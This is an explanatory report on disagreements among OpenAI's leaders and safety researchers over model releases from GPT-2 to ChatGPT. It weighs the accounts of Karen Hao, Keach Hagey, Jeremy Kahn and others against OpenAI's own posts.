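# Internal disputes over releasing AI models at OpenAI before ChatGPT: what the reporting and books say and how far to trust them

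## OpenAI's groups and its releases from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, a chatbot it released to the public on November 30, 2022. Between early 2019 and that launch, it turned from a nonprofit research laboratory into a business that sold access to its models, and people inside it disagreed about which models outsiders should get, how soon, and under what rules. Journalists have described a split between staff who wanted to sell the models and researchers who feared what the models might do. OpenAI describes the same years as a gradual effort to learn how to release models safely by releasing them. Releasing or deploying a model means making it usable by people outside the company, through a product, an online interface or published files.

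### A nonprofit with a company inside it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Sam Altman, then head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk were its co-chairs; Ilya Sutskever directed research and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a feature for Fortune magazine, reported that the founders worried that Google, which had recently bought the London laboratory DeepMind, might monopolize human-level AI. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and $1 billion from donors. It received far less, and when Musk later sued, OpenAI (2024) said he had given under $45 million and other donors a little over $90 million.

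In 2018 OpenAI adopted a Charter, a short statement of principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the Charter, OpenAI states that its primary duty is to humanity. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

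But the Charter also states that advocacy for safety would not be enough, and that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect. Both a researcher who wanted to hold a model back and a manager who wanted to build faster and raise more money could therefore cite the Charter. It has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model.

Staying at the cutting edge cost more than donors were giving. On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, that could raise the billions it expected to spend on computing. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, set at 100 times the stake for the first round, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests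 might conflict with the mission. OpenAI said the company would focus on new technology, "not commercial products," and leave the question of how to make money until after safe AGI existed.

That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover costs but "would mean changing our focus." The company planned to license some of its technology instead, but it launched a product less than a year later.

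### Scaling, the API and human feedback

Much of the computing bill came from one research bet, scaling, which means improving a model by using more data, more computing power and more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The GPT models learn one task, predicting the next word of a text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was "a direct scale-up" of the original GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and the data. It had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many, and learned from 570 gigabytes, about 14 times as much text.

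GPT-3 worked in much the same way as GPT-2, but it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from making the model larger. Scale mattered to both the commercial and the safety arguments. Each larger model cost more, which made revenue more pressing, and brought abilities that nobody had designed, which made the harms harder to foresee.

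How a developer releases a model matters as much as the model's size. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2's weights (its parameters), which anyone could copy and alter and which OpenAI could not recall. It released GPT-3 through an API, or application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued for this kind of arrangement in general on safety grounds, because a developer that keeps a system on its own servers can restrict how people use it and prevent them from modifying it.

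An API also lets a company charge for access. OpenAI (2020) said it chose an API over publishing the models first to earn income for its research, second because such large models are difficult and expensive to run, and third so that it could respond to misuse. Former employees told Kahn that protecting the company's intellectual property also played a part. These reasons are compatible, so it is hard to infer OpenAI's motive from the choice alone.

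The last piece of technology is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so it could be hard to get it to do what a user wanted. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2022), human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message, and the company used the rankings to build a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers by how much people would like them. An algorithm then adjusted the chatbot so that its answers earned higher scores, and the team repeated the process several times.

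OpenAI had already used the method on GPT-3, with prompts that people had sent through the API. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presents the result, InstructGPT. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the work began without a commercial purpose, as research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but developers then overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3. This is the company's own account, but the technique clearly had commercial value, because it turned a text predictor into ChatGPT. Safety work therefore did not only hold products back.

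### The releases

- **GPT-2, February 14, 2019.** OpenAI announced a text generator but withheld the full model for fear of misuse, publishing only a small version. The full model followed nine months later, at the end of what OpenAI called a staged release.
- **GPT-3 paper, May 2020.** *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described eight sizes of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Outsiders could read about them but not yet use them.
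- **OpenAI API, June 11, 2020.** Selected customers and researchers got access to GPT-3 models in a private beta. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, reported it as the laboratory's first step into the corporate world.
- **Microsoft's GPT-3 license, September 22, 2020.** Microsoft gained the right to use GPT-3 in its own products and services, while API customers, OpenAI (2020) assured them, would keep their access.
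- **Codex, August 10, 2021.** OpenAI (2021) opened a private beta of a GPT-3 descendant that writes computer code. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant launched a month before, already ran on it.
- **DALL·E 2, April 2022.** This image generator went first to a limited number of trusted users. From May, wrote Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, the company planned to add up to 1,000 people a week, and a wider beta began in July.
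- **ChatGPT, November 30, 2022.** OpenAI offered the chatbot free as a "research preview," its label for a release meant to gather feedback. More than a million people tried it within five days, Kahn reported.

From the API to DALL·E 2, OpenAI gave a small group access first, then let in more people as it grew more confident. Testers also tried ChatGPT before its release, but anyone could sign up on launch day. This change was less abrupt than it looks, because OpenAI had already dropped the API's waiting list by March 2022, saying it had become better at detecting misuse.

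### Who the safety staff were

"Safety staff" covers people with quite different jobs and powers. In March 2019 OpenAI LP had around 100 employees in three areas: capabilities, safety and policy. The best-known faction, which the journalist Karen Hao calls the "Safety clan," did not fit neatly into any one area. It consisted of researchers around Dario Amodei who worried about severe harm from advanced AI and also built the models they worried about. Amodei was vice president of research. In the notice of his departure, OpenAI (2020) credited him with work on both GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the research direction alongside Sutskever. He is also named on the GPT-2 announcement, with the policy specialists Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. The group's influence came from rank and from running the research, which gave it much more power than advisers have. That influence ended when Amodei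 and several colleagues left in late 2020 to start a rival company, Anthropic.

The Applied group, which turned models into products and dealt with customers, took shape in 2020 around the API. Mira Murati, praised in the same notice for leading the API rollout, took charge of research, product and partnerships as Amodei left, with safety as a key part of the role. One executive was now responsible for both selling the models and making them safe. Sutskever told Kahn that safety had been "localized to one team" before the split and had since become every team's responsibility. That could mean that more people worked on safety, or that nobody in particular had the standing to object. The anonymous former employees who spoke to Kahn leaned toward the second reading, and one called the leadership's talk of safety a fig leaf for business concerns.

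Four kinds of safety work continued after the departures:

| Staff | Work | Where they could affect a release |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers, led by Jan Leike, formerly of DeepMind | Training methods such as RLHF | How the model behaves |
| Policy researchers, led by Miles Brundage | Studying risks and likely misuse | Advice on who gets access and on what terms |
| Product safety staff, among them Steven Adler | Rules for what customers may build | Approval of particular uses |
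| Trust and safety staff, among them Dave Willner | Detecting abuse and enforcing the rules | Mostly after launch |

These jobs overlapped. Brundage, Leike and Adler signed the 2022 *Lessons learned* post together. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the Codex paper, lists Leike and Brundage as authors, along with Amodei, who had left OpenAI half a year earlier. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page credits Brundage, Adler and Willner in a category shared with communications and legal staff, whereas the ChatGPT announcement thanks Leike but none of those three. A credit shows only that someone contributed, not whether that person could have delayed the release, and a missing name may just reflect how somebody drew up the list.

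### Stopping, delaying and shaping

Safety staff can influence a release in three ways. They can stop the company from releasing a model or some form of it, they can delay the release, or they can help decide who gets access, what uses the company forbids, and what the model will refuse to do. A person may have one kind of influence without the others.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after a nine-month delay, but it much more often released models with conditions. It reviewed each application built on the GPT-3 API before the application could go live, and it asked early DALL·E 2 users not to share realistic images that included faces. It capped the length of GPT-3's output because it feared long pieces of disinformation, then found in a pilot study that such limits had little effect on rule-breaking. Limits on usage, meant to curb spam, also helped customers control their spending.

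None of the seven releases above is a case of stopping, perhaps because outsiders may never hear of a model that the company keeps internal. They learn of a delay only when somebody reveals the original date, but they can read the conditions on a release in published policies. The public record therefore probably overstates shaping relative to stopping and delay, and correcting it requires witnesses or internal documents.

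OpenAI widened access to DALL·E 2 in the summer of 2022, but accounts of why it did so differ. A former employee told Kahn that the company dropped its limits as soon as Midjourney and Stability AI brought out competing image generators. OpenAI said that careful testing had given it confidence in its safety systems.

### The main accounts

Karen Hao profiled OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in February 2020 and returned to it in her book *Empire of AI* (2025); she describes commercial pressure on a safety-minded group. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summed up the profile as showing a company buckling under its own ambition. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) and her 2026 newspaper reporting give more weight to power, credit and distrust among the leaders. OpenAI's posts present gradual release as a way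 to learn about safety. Kahn's feature, written within two months of ChatGPT's launch, contrasts the accounts of named executives with those of unnamed former staff.

Two questions apply to all of them. The first is what happened: who objected to which release, on what grounds, and whether the objection changed anything. The second is how outsiders know, since a dated document, a named witness and an anonymous former employee are not equally reliable. Sources disagree even on basic dates. Kahn writes that Altman became chief executive in May 2019, but OpenAI's announcement of March 11 that year already lists him in the job. Kahn also dates the break that produced Anthropic to 2021, but OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on December 29, 2020.

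## Karen Hao's account: commercial pressure against a safety-minded group

Karen Hao has written three accounts of OpenAI, and the later two describe a conflict that the first does not. She profiled the lab for MIT Technology Review in February 2020, four months before it launched its first product. In November 2023 she and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic, which tried to explain why the board had suddenly fired Sam Altman. Her book *Empire of AI* came out in May 2025.

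By the time of her book, Hao argued roughly that OpenAI set out to reach AGI by making models bigger, which cost more than donors would pay. In her account, its leaders took money from Microsoft and accepted obligations in return. Those obligations, together with the leaders' own desire for growth, pushed the company to sell what it built. The researchers who most feared the models kept losing arguments until they left. Hao does not side with those researchers, because she thinks they shared the belief that caused the trouble, which was that AGI was coming and that people like them ought to control it.

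### What Hao reported in 2020

Hao spent three days reporting from OpenAI's San Francisco office in August 2019, weeks after Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. She interviewed nearly three dozen people and obtained some internal documents. Many current and former employees would speak only anonymously. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) opens with the employees' annual vote on when AGI would arrive, in which half bet that it would come within 15 years.

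Hao's main finding, quoted by The Next Web, was that OpenAI's public claims did not match how it operated "behind closed doors." She blamed competition and the constant need for money for eroding the founders' commitment to openness. Other outlets read the profile the same way. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, described the charge as trading ideals for money and focused on the for-profit arm created in 2019. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* listed OpenAI's struggles as profitability, transparency about its breakthroughs and business practices, and diversity.

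Hao reported that the switch to a capped-profit company had rattled many employees, and that the leaders circulated an internal list of questions and answers to reassure them. One of the questions was whether they could trust OpenAI. But she described this as a worry about what the company was becoming, and she did not describe the worried employees as a group with its own agenda.

She also explained why the laboratory needed so much money. Some AI researchers thought that all the techniques needed for AGI already existed and only had to be scaled up and combined, while others thought that the field needed a wholly new approach. Hao wrote in *The messy, secretive reality* that most fell somewhere in between, but OpenAI sat almost entirely at the "scale-and-assemble" end. Most of its breakthroughs had come from applying far more computing power to ideas from other laboratories. A company with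 that strategy has to keep finding larger sums, which is part of her later argument.

The profile discusses essentially one release decision, GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced and held back a year earlier. Outside researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI's staff told Hao that holding the model back had been a careful experiment, agreed on after a series of internal debates. Even if they had been too cautious this time, they said, it would set a precedent for more dangerous work. Hao was skeptical about how the company managed the backlash, and she quoted an internal document about winning over the research community. She described a dispute between OpenAI and its outside critics, and reported a consensus within the company.

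The profile does not describe a safety faction trying to stop a commercial release, largely because OpenAI had nothing to sell until June 2020 and Dario Amodei did not leave until that December. But it also leaves out the safety group's anger about the Microsoft deal, which was already seven months old when Hao published. That anger became central to her book. Perhaps her sources did not yet want to talk about it, because people who still worked together in early 2020 had reasons for discretion that former colleagues at rival companies did not have in 2025. The 2020 profile is good early evidence of the financial pressure and secrecy that Hao later used to explain the fight over deployment, but not of the fight itself.

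### OpenAI's response to the profile

Inverse reported that Elon Musk, who had stepped down from OpenAI in 2018, reacted publicly by calling for transparency and regulation and tweeting that his confidence in Amodei "for safety is not high." In hindsight, Amodei was an odd target, because he led the researchers whom Hao would later call the Safety clan.

Altman responded in an email to the staff, which Hao later obtained and described in *Empire of AI*. He said the article was bad but not catastrophic, and he accepted as fair its criticism that OpenAI's public image differed from the reality. He proposed to fix this with better messaging. He defended the restructuring and the greater confidentiality as sensible ways to adapt, and suggested that the company wait a few weeks and then stress its commitment to its original principles. He added that the planned API might be a good way to talk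 about openness and sharing benefits. He was most troubled by the leak of internal documents, which OpenAI had begun to investigate. He also told staff that Amodei's work and AI safety were critical to the mission. OpenAI did not speak to Hao again for three years.

This email is some of the best support for the 2020 profile, because in it Altman privately conceded the profile's main point. It is much weaker support for the later story. In February 2020 Altman was defending Amodei against an outsider, and the email shows no sign that the two were already at odds. It also shows that Altman saw the API partly as an answer to the charge of secrecy, months before anyone outside OpenAI could use it.

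### The factions appear in 2023

Hao returned to OpenAI's internal politics in an article with Warzel, published days after the board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. *The Saga at OpenAI*, from Tech Policy Press, reports that they interviewed ten current and former employees. The article also used research for the book Hao was writing, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog in *20th November 2023*. Willison thought the article strongly supported the theory that Altman was fired because of deep disagreement between people who wanted to reach the market quickly and people who wanted cautious progress toward AGI.

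Hao and Warzel described two camps, one that shared Silicon Valley's optimism and wanted to commercialize quickly, and another that feared AI could threaten humanity's existence. The camps had coexisted for years, sometimes uneasily, until ChatGPT upset the balance. Altman and Greg Brockman then pressed for more commercialization, while Ilya Sutskever grew more worried about whether the company was still serving the nonprofit's mission. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 frustrated the alignment team.

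The 2020 profile described a company whose conduct had drifted from its promises, while the later article described two groups of employees with incompatible ideas of what the company should do. The change partly reflects the API, the departure of Amodei's group, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which all came between the two pieces. It also reflects the timing of the interviews, because the ten people interviewed had just watched their company nearly collapse, and people explaining a crisis tend to describe earlier quarrels as steps toward it. Their testimony is strongest on 2023. For the years before ChatGPT, it needs support from documents of the time, or from people who were there and had no need to account for the firing.

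### The three clans

*Empire of AI* draws on many more sources. C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes Hao's count of "over 300 interviews with around 260 people," along with a large collection of correspondence and documents. *Decolonizing the Future*, Hendrix's interview with Hao, gives the same figures and adds that the reporting took seven years. Not all of those people could speak about OpenAI, because the book also covers subjects such as data workers in Kenya and Venezuela. Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog that rounds the total to 250, puts the number of current and former OpenAI employees and executives at about 90, which is nine times as many OpenAI sources as Hao and Warzel had for the Atlantic article.

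In her author's note, Hao says she quotes emails, documents and Slack messages only where she has a copy or where they appear in lawsuits, with one exception that she flags. Otherwise she paraphrases. She says she reconstructs dialogue, mostly from participants' memories and notes from the time, and requires at least two people, or documents, to support each scene and number. She also warns that naming someone does not mean she spoke to them. Readers can therefore put more weight on the book's quoted emails than on its quoted conversations.

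For the years before 2021, the book sorts OpenAI's staff into three clans:

- **Exploratory Research** wanted above all to advance what AI systems could do.
- **Safety** worried about severe harm from those systems.
- **Startup** wanted to move fast and get things built and used.

The division into groups predates Hao's account. She cites an email to staff in which Altman called the company's groups "tribes." He wrote it at the time, so hindsight did not shape it. Altman was describing tendencies he wanted to manage, so the email is good evidence that he saw separate groups with different priorities, but it is not evidence that any of them had tried to block a release.

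Benjamin Mann, who worked on GPT-3 and then co-founded Anthropic, gave a matching first-hand account on the record. In *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), the transcript of a podcast from that July, he recalls Altman speaking of safety, research and startup tribes that had to keep one another in check. Mann disliked the idea. OpenAI's stated mission was to make the arrival of AGI safe and beneficial, so he thought safety should have been the whole company's purpose, rather than one interest for the other two to restrain. When hard choices had to be made, Mann said, he and his colleagues felt that safety "wasn't the top priority."

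He also acknowledged that someone who expected safety to be easy, or who thought a very bad outcome was extremely unlikely, might reasonably act as OpenAI's leaders did. So in his telling, the two sides disagreed about how large the risk was, and neither needed to be acting in bad faith.

Mann's account has two weaknesses as confirmation of Hao's. He holds a senior job at a competitor whose reputation rests on caring more about safety than OpenAI does. He also spoke two months after Hao's book appeared, so it may have influenced his memory, although he uses Altman's word "tribe" and says he heard it from Altman. The podcast's billing exaggerated his claim. Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment* promised the inside story of leaving OpenAI "with the entire safety team." Mann said the group was basically the leads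 of all the safety teams, and OpenAI kept doing safety research after they left.

The clans were outlooks, and individual employees often crossed between them. Mann left because of safety, but at OpenAI he was a first author of the GPT-3 paper, gave demonstrations to Microsoft to help raise the $1 billion, and moved GPT-3 onto Microsoft's systems so that Microsoft could offer it through its cloud. Hao's scheme puts him in Safety, although his work would have suited any of the three clans. Startup does not correspond neatly to the Applied group either, because Applied took shape only in 2020 and the most important advocates of moving fast were the company's top executives.

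### Scale fast, release slowly

Hao's account of what the Safety clan wanted is the most useful part of her book for understanding the later disputes. The group did not oppose building larger models. One of Amodei's teams had been developing ways to train AI systems on human preferences, beginning with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips, and he wanted to try the method on language. The first GPT was too weak for this, and he told Hao in 2019 that he needed a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values." He worked with Alec Radford, the researcher behind the first GPT. While Radford collected more data, Amodei and other safety researchers trained the successively larger models that led to GPT-2.

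Mann's memories support this reasoning. The group had tried to make AI safer through debate, a method in which models argue against each other so that people can judge their claims more easily, but got almost no results because the models were not good enough. Researchers who thought this way saw bigger models as tools for safety research. Mann said in 2025 that debate now worked.

After GPT-2, they faced the problem that a larger language model might be more dangerous in the ways OpenAI had warned about. According to Hao, Amodei argued that the company should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it could increase its lead over competitors and have time to work on safety. Altman agreed. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand of the advanced chips in a new supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when researchers considered a few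 dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual increase, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. But Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Amodei soon became vice president of research.

The four men agreed on building GPT-3 but had different reasons, and only Amodei's required OpenAI to hold the model back afterward. His plan also made holding back harder. Training the model took ten thousand chips, which Microsoft paid for, and a company that raises that much money to get ahead will have trouble holding back once it is ahead. This is probably the strongest point in Hao's case, and it does not depend on anyone having lied.

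The lead did not stay secret either. Geoffrey Irving, whom Hao describes as a former research lead in the Safety clan, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI that argued for scaling up language models. DeepMind put more resources into the approach after the API launch. At Google, the research chief Jeff Dean urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them.

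OpenAI had justified its hurry by saying that somebody else would build such models anyway. Hao disputes this, arguing that no other company, in Silicon Valley or in China, put comparable money into scaling before ChatGPT showed that it could make money. If she is right, the safety group helped start the race it was trying to win. Her claim is hard to check because it is about what would have happened without OpenAI, and DeepMind's interest in 2020 is some evidence against it.

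### The Microsoft deal

By the spring of 2019, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wanted to invest in OpenAI, but Bill Gates was still unconvinced. OpenAI's robotic hand and its program for playing the video game Dota 2 had not excited him. He wanted a model that could digest books, grasp scientific concepts and answer questions about them. So that April a small group of OpenAI researchers took an enlarged GPT-2 to Seattle for what they called the Gates Demo, and it swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. Language models were the line of work that Amodei's group had pushed hardest, and they helped win an investment that the group came to regret.

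When OpenAI announced the investment in July, it named Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. Amodei's group understood that Microsoft would expect something in return for the billion dollars. One member told Hao that the group's members were pragmatic people who expected the company to raise money and do commercial work. This person was troubled that OpenAI was trading away something nobody yet fully understood.

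In Hao's account, the group was then shocked to learn the range of technologies Altman had promised Microsoft in return for its investment, because it did not match what they had understood from him. They concluded that if a future model turned out to have safety problems, these commitments would make it much harder, perhaps impossible, to prevent its deployment. They also could no longer be sure that Altman was honest with them.

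The worry about deployment makes sense. While only OpenAI had a model, its leaders could simply not release it. Once a partner had a right to the model and a copy in its own data centers, they would have to ask the partner to give something up, and that partner also supplied the computers for the next model. In September 2020 Microsoft got the right to use GPT-3 in its own products, and Mann's work on moving the model to Microsoft's cloud helped put that into practice.

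However, the group was objecting to something that might happen. Hao does not describe a model from these years that the safety group judged too dangerous and Microsoft obtained anyway. She also gives more detail about the group's reaction to the contract than about its wording, so readers cannot tell how firm the promises were or what exceptions they allowed. The episode is good evidence that these researchers expected to lose control over releases, but weaker evidence that they had lost it by 2019.

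*Gods and Demons*, the tenth chapter of the book, helps explain why they took it so hard. Many in the Safety clan were early followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation. Its central tool is expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. By that measure, even an unlikely catastrophe can outweigh everything else if it would wipe out humanity and every future generation. Amodei took that possibility very seriously. When he found that Altman had been opaque about the Microsoft deal, and seemed to tell people whatever would win their agreement, he saw a possible danger to humanity's fate, not just the usual conduct of a Silicon Valley executive.

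Amodei has since given his own reasons for leaving, which fit Hao's account only in part. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he said he left because he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. He said that although he had led the GPT-3 project, people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and release strategy. This is direct, named testimony about who controlled releases, from the person best placed to know, but his complaint is about Altman's character and who made the decisions, and commercial pressure is secondary. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to the book, gives a simpler version, in which the leaders launched the GPT-3 API despite the safety team's worries and mostly overruled its later requests for tighter controls, which drove Amodei out. It also calls Amodei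 "the head of Safety," though he was vice president of research. This version obscures how much power he had and how many of the decisions leading up to the dispute were his own.

### Doomers, Boomers and a shared belief

Hao calls the departure of Amodei's group "The Divorce," but she still writes of a Safety clan at OpenAI afterward. By estimates she cites, grants to AI safety research from backers of effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Online forums encouraged people to take jobs at the big laboratories, especially those that seemed to need watching, and the newcomers joined Anthropic and replenished the Safety clan at OpenAI. They brought with them the terms "timeline," for how soon someone expected AGI, and "p(doom)," for the probability someone gave to AGI ending in catastrophe.

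A countermovement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, followed. It began largely as a joke about effective altruism and became a creed that makes the fastest possible technological progress a moral duty. People came to call the two sides Doomers and Boomers. Some saw Anthropic as representing the Doomers and OpenAI the Boomers, while others thought the two sides were fighting over OpenAI. Many could not tell where Altman stood, because he had seemed sympathetic to both. The more charitable of them thought he had the difficult job of representing everyone in the company.

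The labels "Boomer" and "Doomer" suit 2023 much better than 2019. Hao herself writes that Amodei wanted to speed up the development of AI while slowing its adoption, which is a Boomer's position on building and a Doomer's on release. Applying the labels to the GPT-3 years obscures the fact that the safety group and the executives agreed on development, which was more expensive than release.

Hao builds a larger argument on that agreement, writing that the two camps were "preaching from the same bible." Both treated AGI as nearly inevitable, both cared chiefly about the distant future, and both claimed the moral authority to keep AI development in their own hands. Her 2020 profile opens with an early, mild example, an annual vote in which staff bet on when AGI would come. SuperSummary concludes that fear and hope served the same purpose, because each made the work of a few companies look urgent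 and important to world history. Fear could also serve the executives directly. Hao quotes Altman arguing that "it was time to restrict research publications and model deployments" as the models grew more powerful. Whether or not he believed it, the argument gave OpenAI a respectable reason for the secrecy that she had criticized in 2020.

Hao's own concern is with people neither camp was arguing about. When OpenAI needed a filter for violent and sexual material, it hired workers in Kenya through a contractor to read and label examples for between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. Hao reports that some of them suffered lasting psychological harm. This was safety work in the ordinary sense, and its purpose was to make products fit for release. But it fell outside what the Safety clan usually meant by safety, which Hao regards as a failing of both the clan and the company.

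Hao compares both camps to believers in one religion, an interpretation that many of the people concerned would reject. It explains why the researchers most afraid of large language models were the ones building them, which a simple story of safety against profit cannot. It explains less about releases, where the camps did disagree. Scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with size, data and computing power), code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback had all begun as safety projects, and OpenAI built its commercial success on them. Hao writes that many Doomers felt Altman had taken their work and turned it against the values that had led them to do it.

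## Keach Hagey's account: power, credit and distrust among the leaders

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes the same break that Hao calls "The Divorce" but traces it to older and more ordinary causes. By her account, OpenAI's leaders fought over rank, recognition and one another's honesty for years before the company had a product. She accepts that Dario Amodei and his co-founders left over safety concerns, and adds that they also left with personal grievances that they still hold.

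### Hagey's sources

Hagey (2025) drew on more than 200 interviews for *The Optimist*, which follows Altman from his childhood in St. Louis to his firing and return in November 2023. The biography grew out of a profile that she and her colleague Berber Jin wrote in the spring of 2023, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. Altman cooperated with Hagey, and The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, which reviews her book and Hao's, calls hers something like the authorised version because she had access to Altman, his family and his friends, while Hao had none.

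Hagey's biography is harsh on Altman even though he cooperated with it, which often softens a biography. Transformer's *Book Review* found that both books give a similarly damning picture of him, although Hagey is sometimes too quick to give him the last word. Hagey found complaints about Altman that predate OpenAI. At Loopt, his location-sharing startup, much of the senior management told the board that he sometimes said things that were not true. A Y Combinator partner defended him as moral but said he avoids conflict and moves so fast that he breaks trust. If that is right, OpenAI's leaders could have come to distrust Altman without disagreeing about AI.

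Hagey returned to the subject with Jin in March 2026, in a Wall Street Journal investigation that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. They interviewed current and former employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and people close to the leaders. Having sources on both sides helps, because Anthropic's founders gain from a story about safety and OpenAI's executives gain from one about ambition. But the reporters rarely indicate who described a scene, and some scenes had only two or three participants. The sources also spoke during an open feud, when Amodei had recently called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to his staff and both companies were moving toward stock market listings.

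### Quarrels before there was a product

Hagey and Jin's account begins in early 2016, in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco. Amodei, then a researcher at Google, lived there with his sister Daniela, who worked at the payments company Stripe, and her fiancé Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy inspired by effective altruism. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder who knew Daniela from Stripe, often visited. One day Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that broadcasting the boldest predictions was wise, and Amodei thought the government should hear about sensitive matters first.

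Brockman concluded that the two men did not want the public to know. Years later he saw in the exchange a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the story's significance comes from hindsight. But Big Technology, a newsletter whose 2025 profile of Amodei draws on more than two dozen interviews, also reports that some OpenAI colleagues thought he cared too much about keeping the technology's potential secret and working with the government. The argument in the house was about disclosing forecasts rather than releasing a model, though a person who wants to tell the government first will probably also want to release models slowly.

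Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. The next year Elon Musk, then its main funder, asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the staff of about 60 then lost their jobs, including one person who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. The episode shaped his opinion of the two men who had drawn up the list, though it had nothing to do with AI risk.

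That autumn he hired an ethics and policy adviser, who proposed to OpenAI's leaders that the lab could help AI companies and governments coordinate. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei regarded that as close to treason and considered resigning.

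The journalist Kevin Roose published a fuller version in The Atlantic in September 2026, after more than 150 interviews for a book. The Chinese journalist 龙 (Long) summarised it in detail in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Five people told Roose about Brockman and Sutskever's "Countries Plan" to auction rights to future AGI to governments. They reasoned that states would seize the technology sooner or later, so OpenAI might as well sell it first and use the money to build it. In an email of December 2017, Amodei warned them that the plan would worsen an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy, and might lead to human rights atrocities. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country.

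The email is strong evidence because Amodei wrote it at the time and gave his reasons, all of which concern what a powerful AI might do in the wrong hands. Of the early quarrels, this one comes closest to a dispute about deployment because it was about who should get OpenAI's most powerful system, though no such system existed. It is unclear whether his objection decided the matter. Hagey and Jin report that people discussed the idea only briefly, while in Long's summary the plan lapsed because Microsoft's money made it unnecessary.

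### Altman's promises and the language project

Musk left OpenAI in early 2018 and Altman filled the gap. Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the firings. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Hagey and Jin report that he did. Amodei soon learned from a remark Brockman made in a meeting that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job.

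Someone who can fire the boss is arguably in charge, so Amodei had reason to feel cheated. The episode also fits what other colleagues described much later. According to Transformer, Hagey's book says Mira Murati told a board member that Altman would say whatever got people to do what he wanted and, if that failed, would undermine them. Murati was not one of Amodei's group. But her complaint reached the board years after these events, and readers who know about it will see the pattern in 2018 more easily than people could have at the time.

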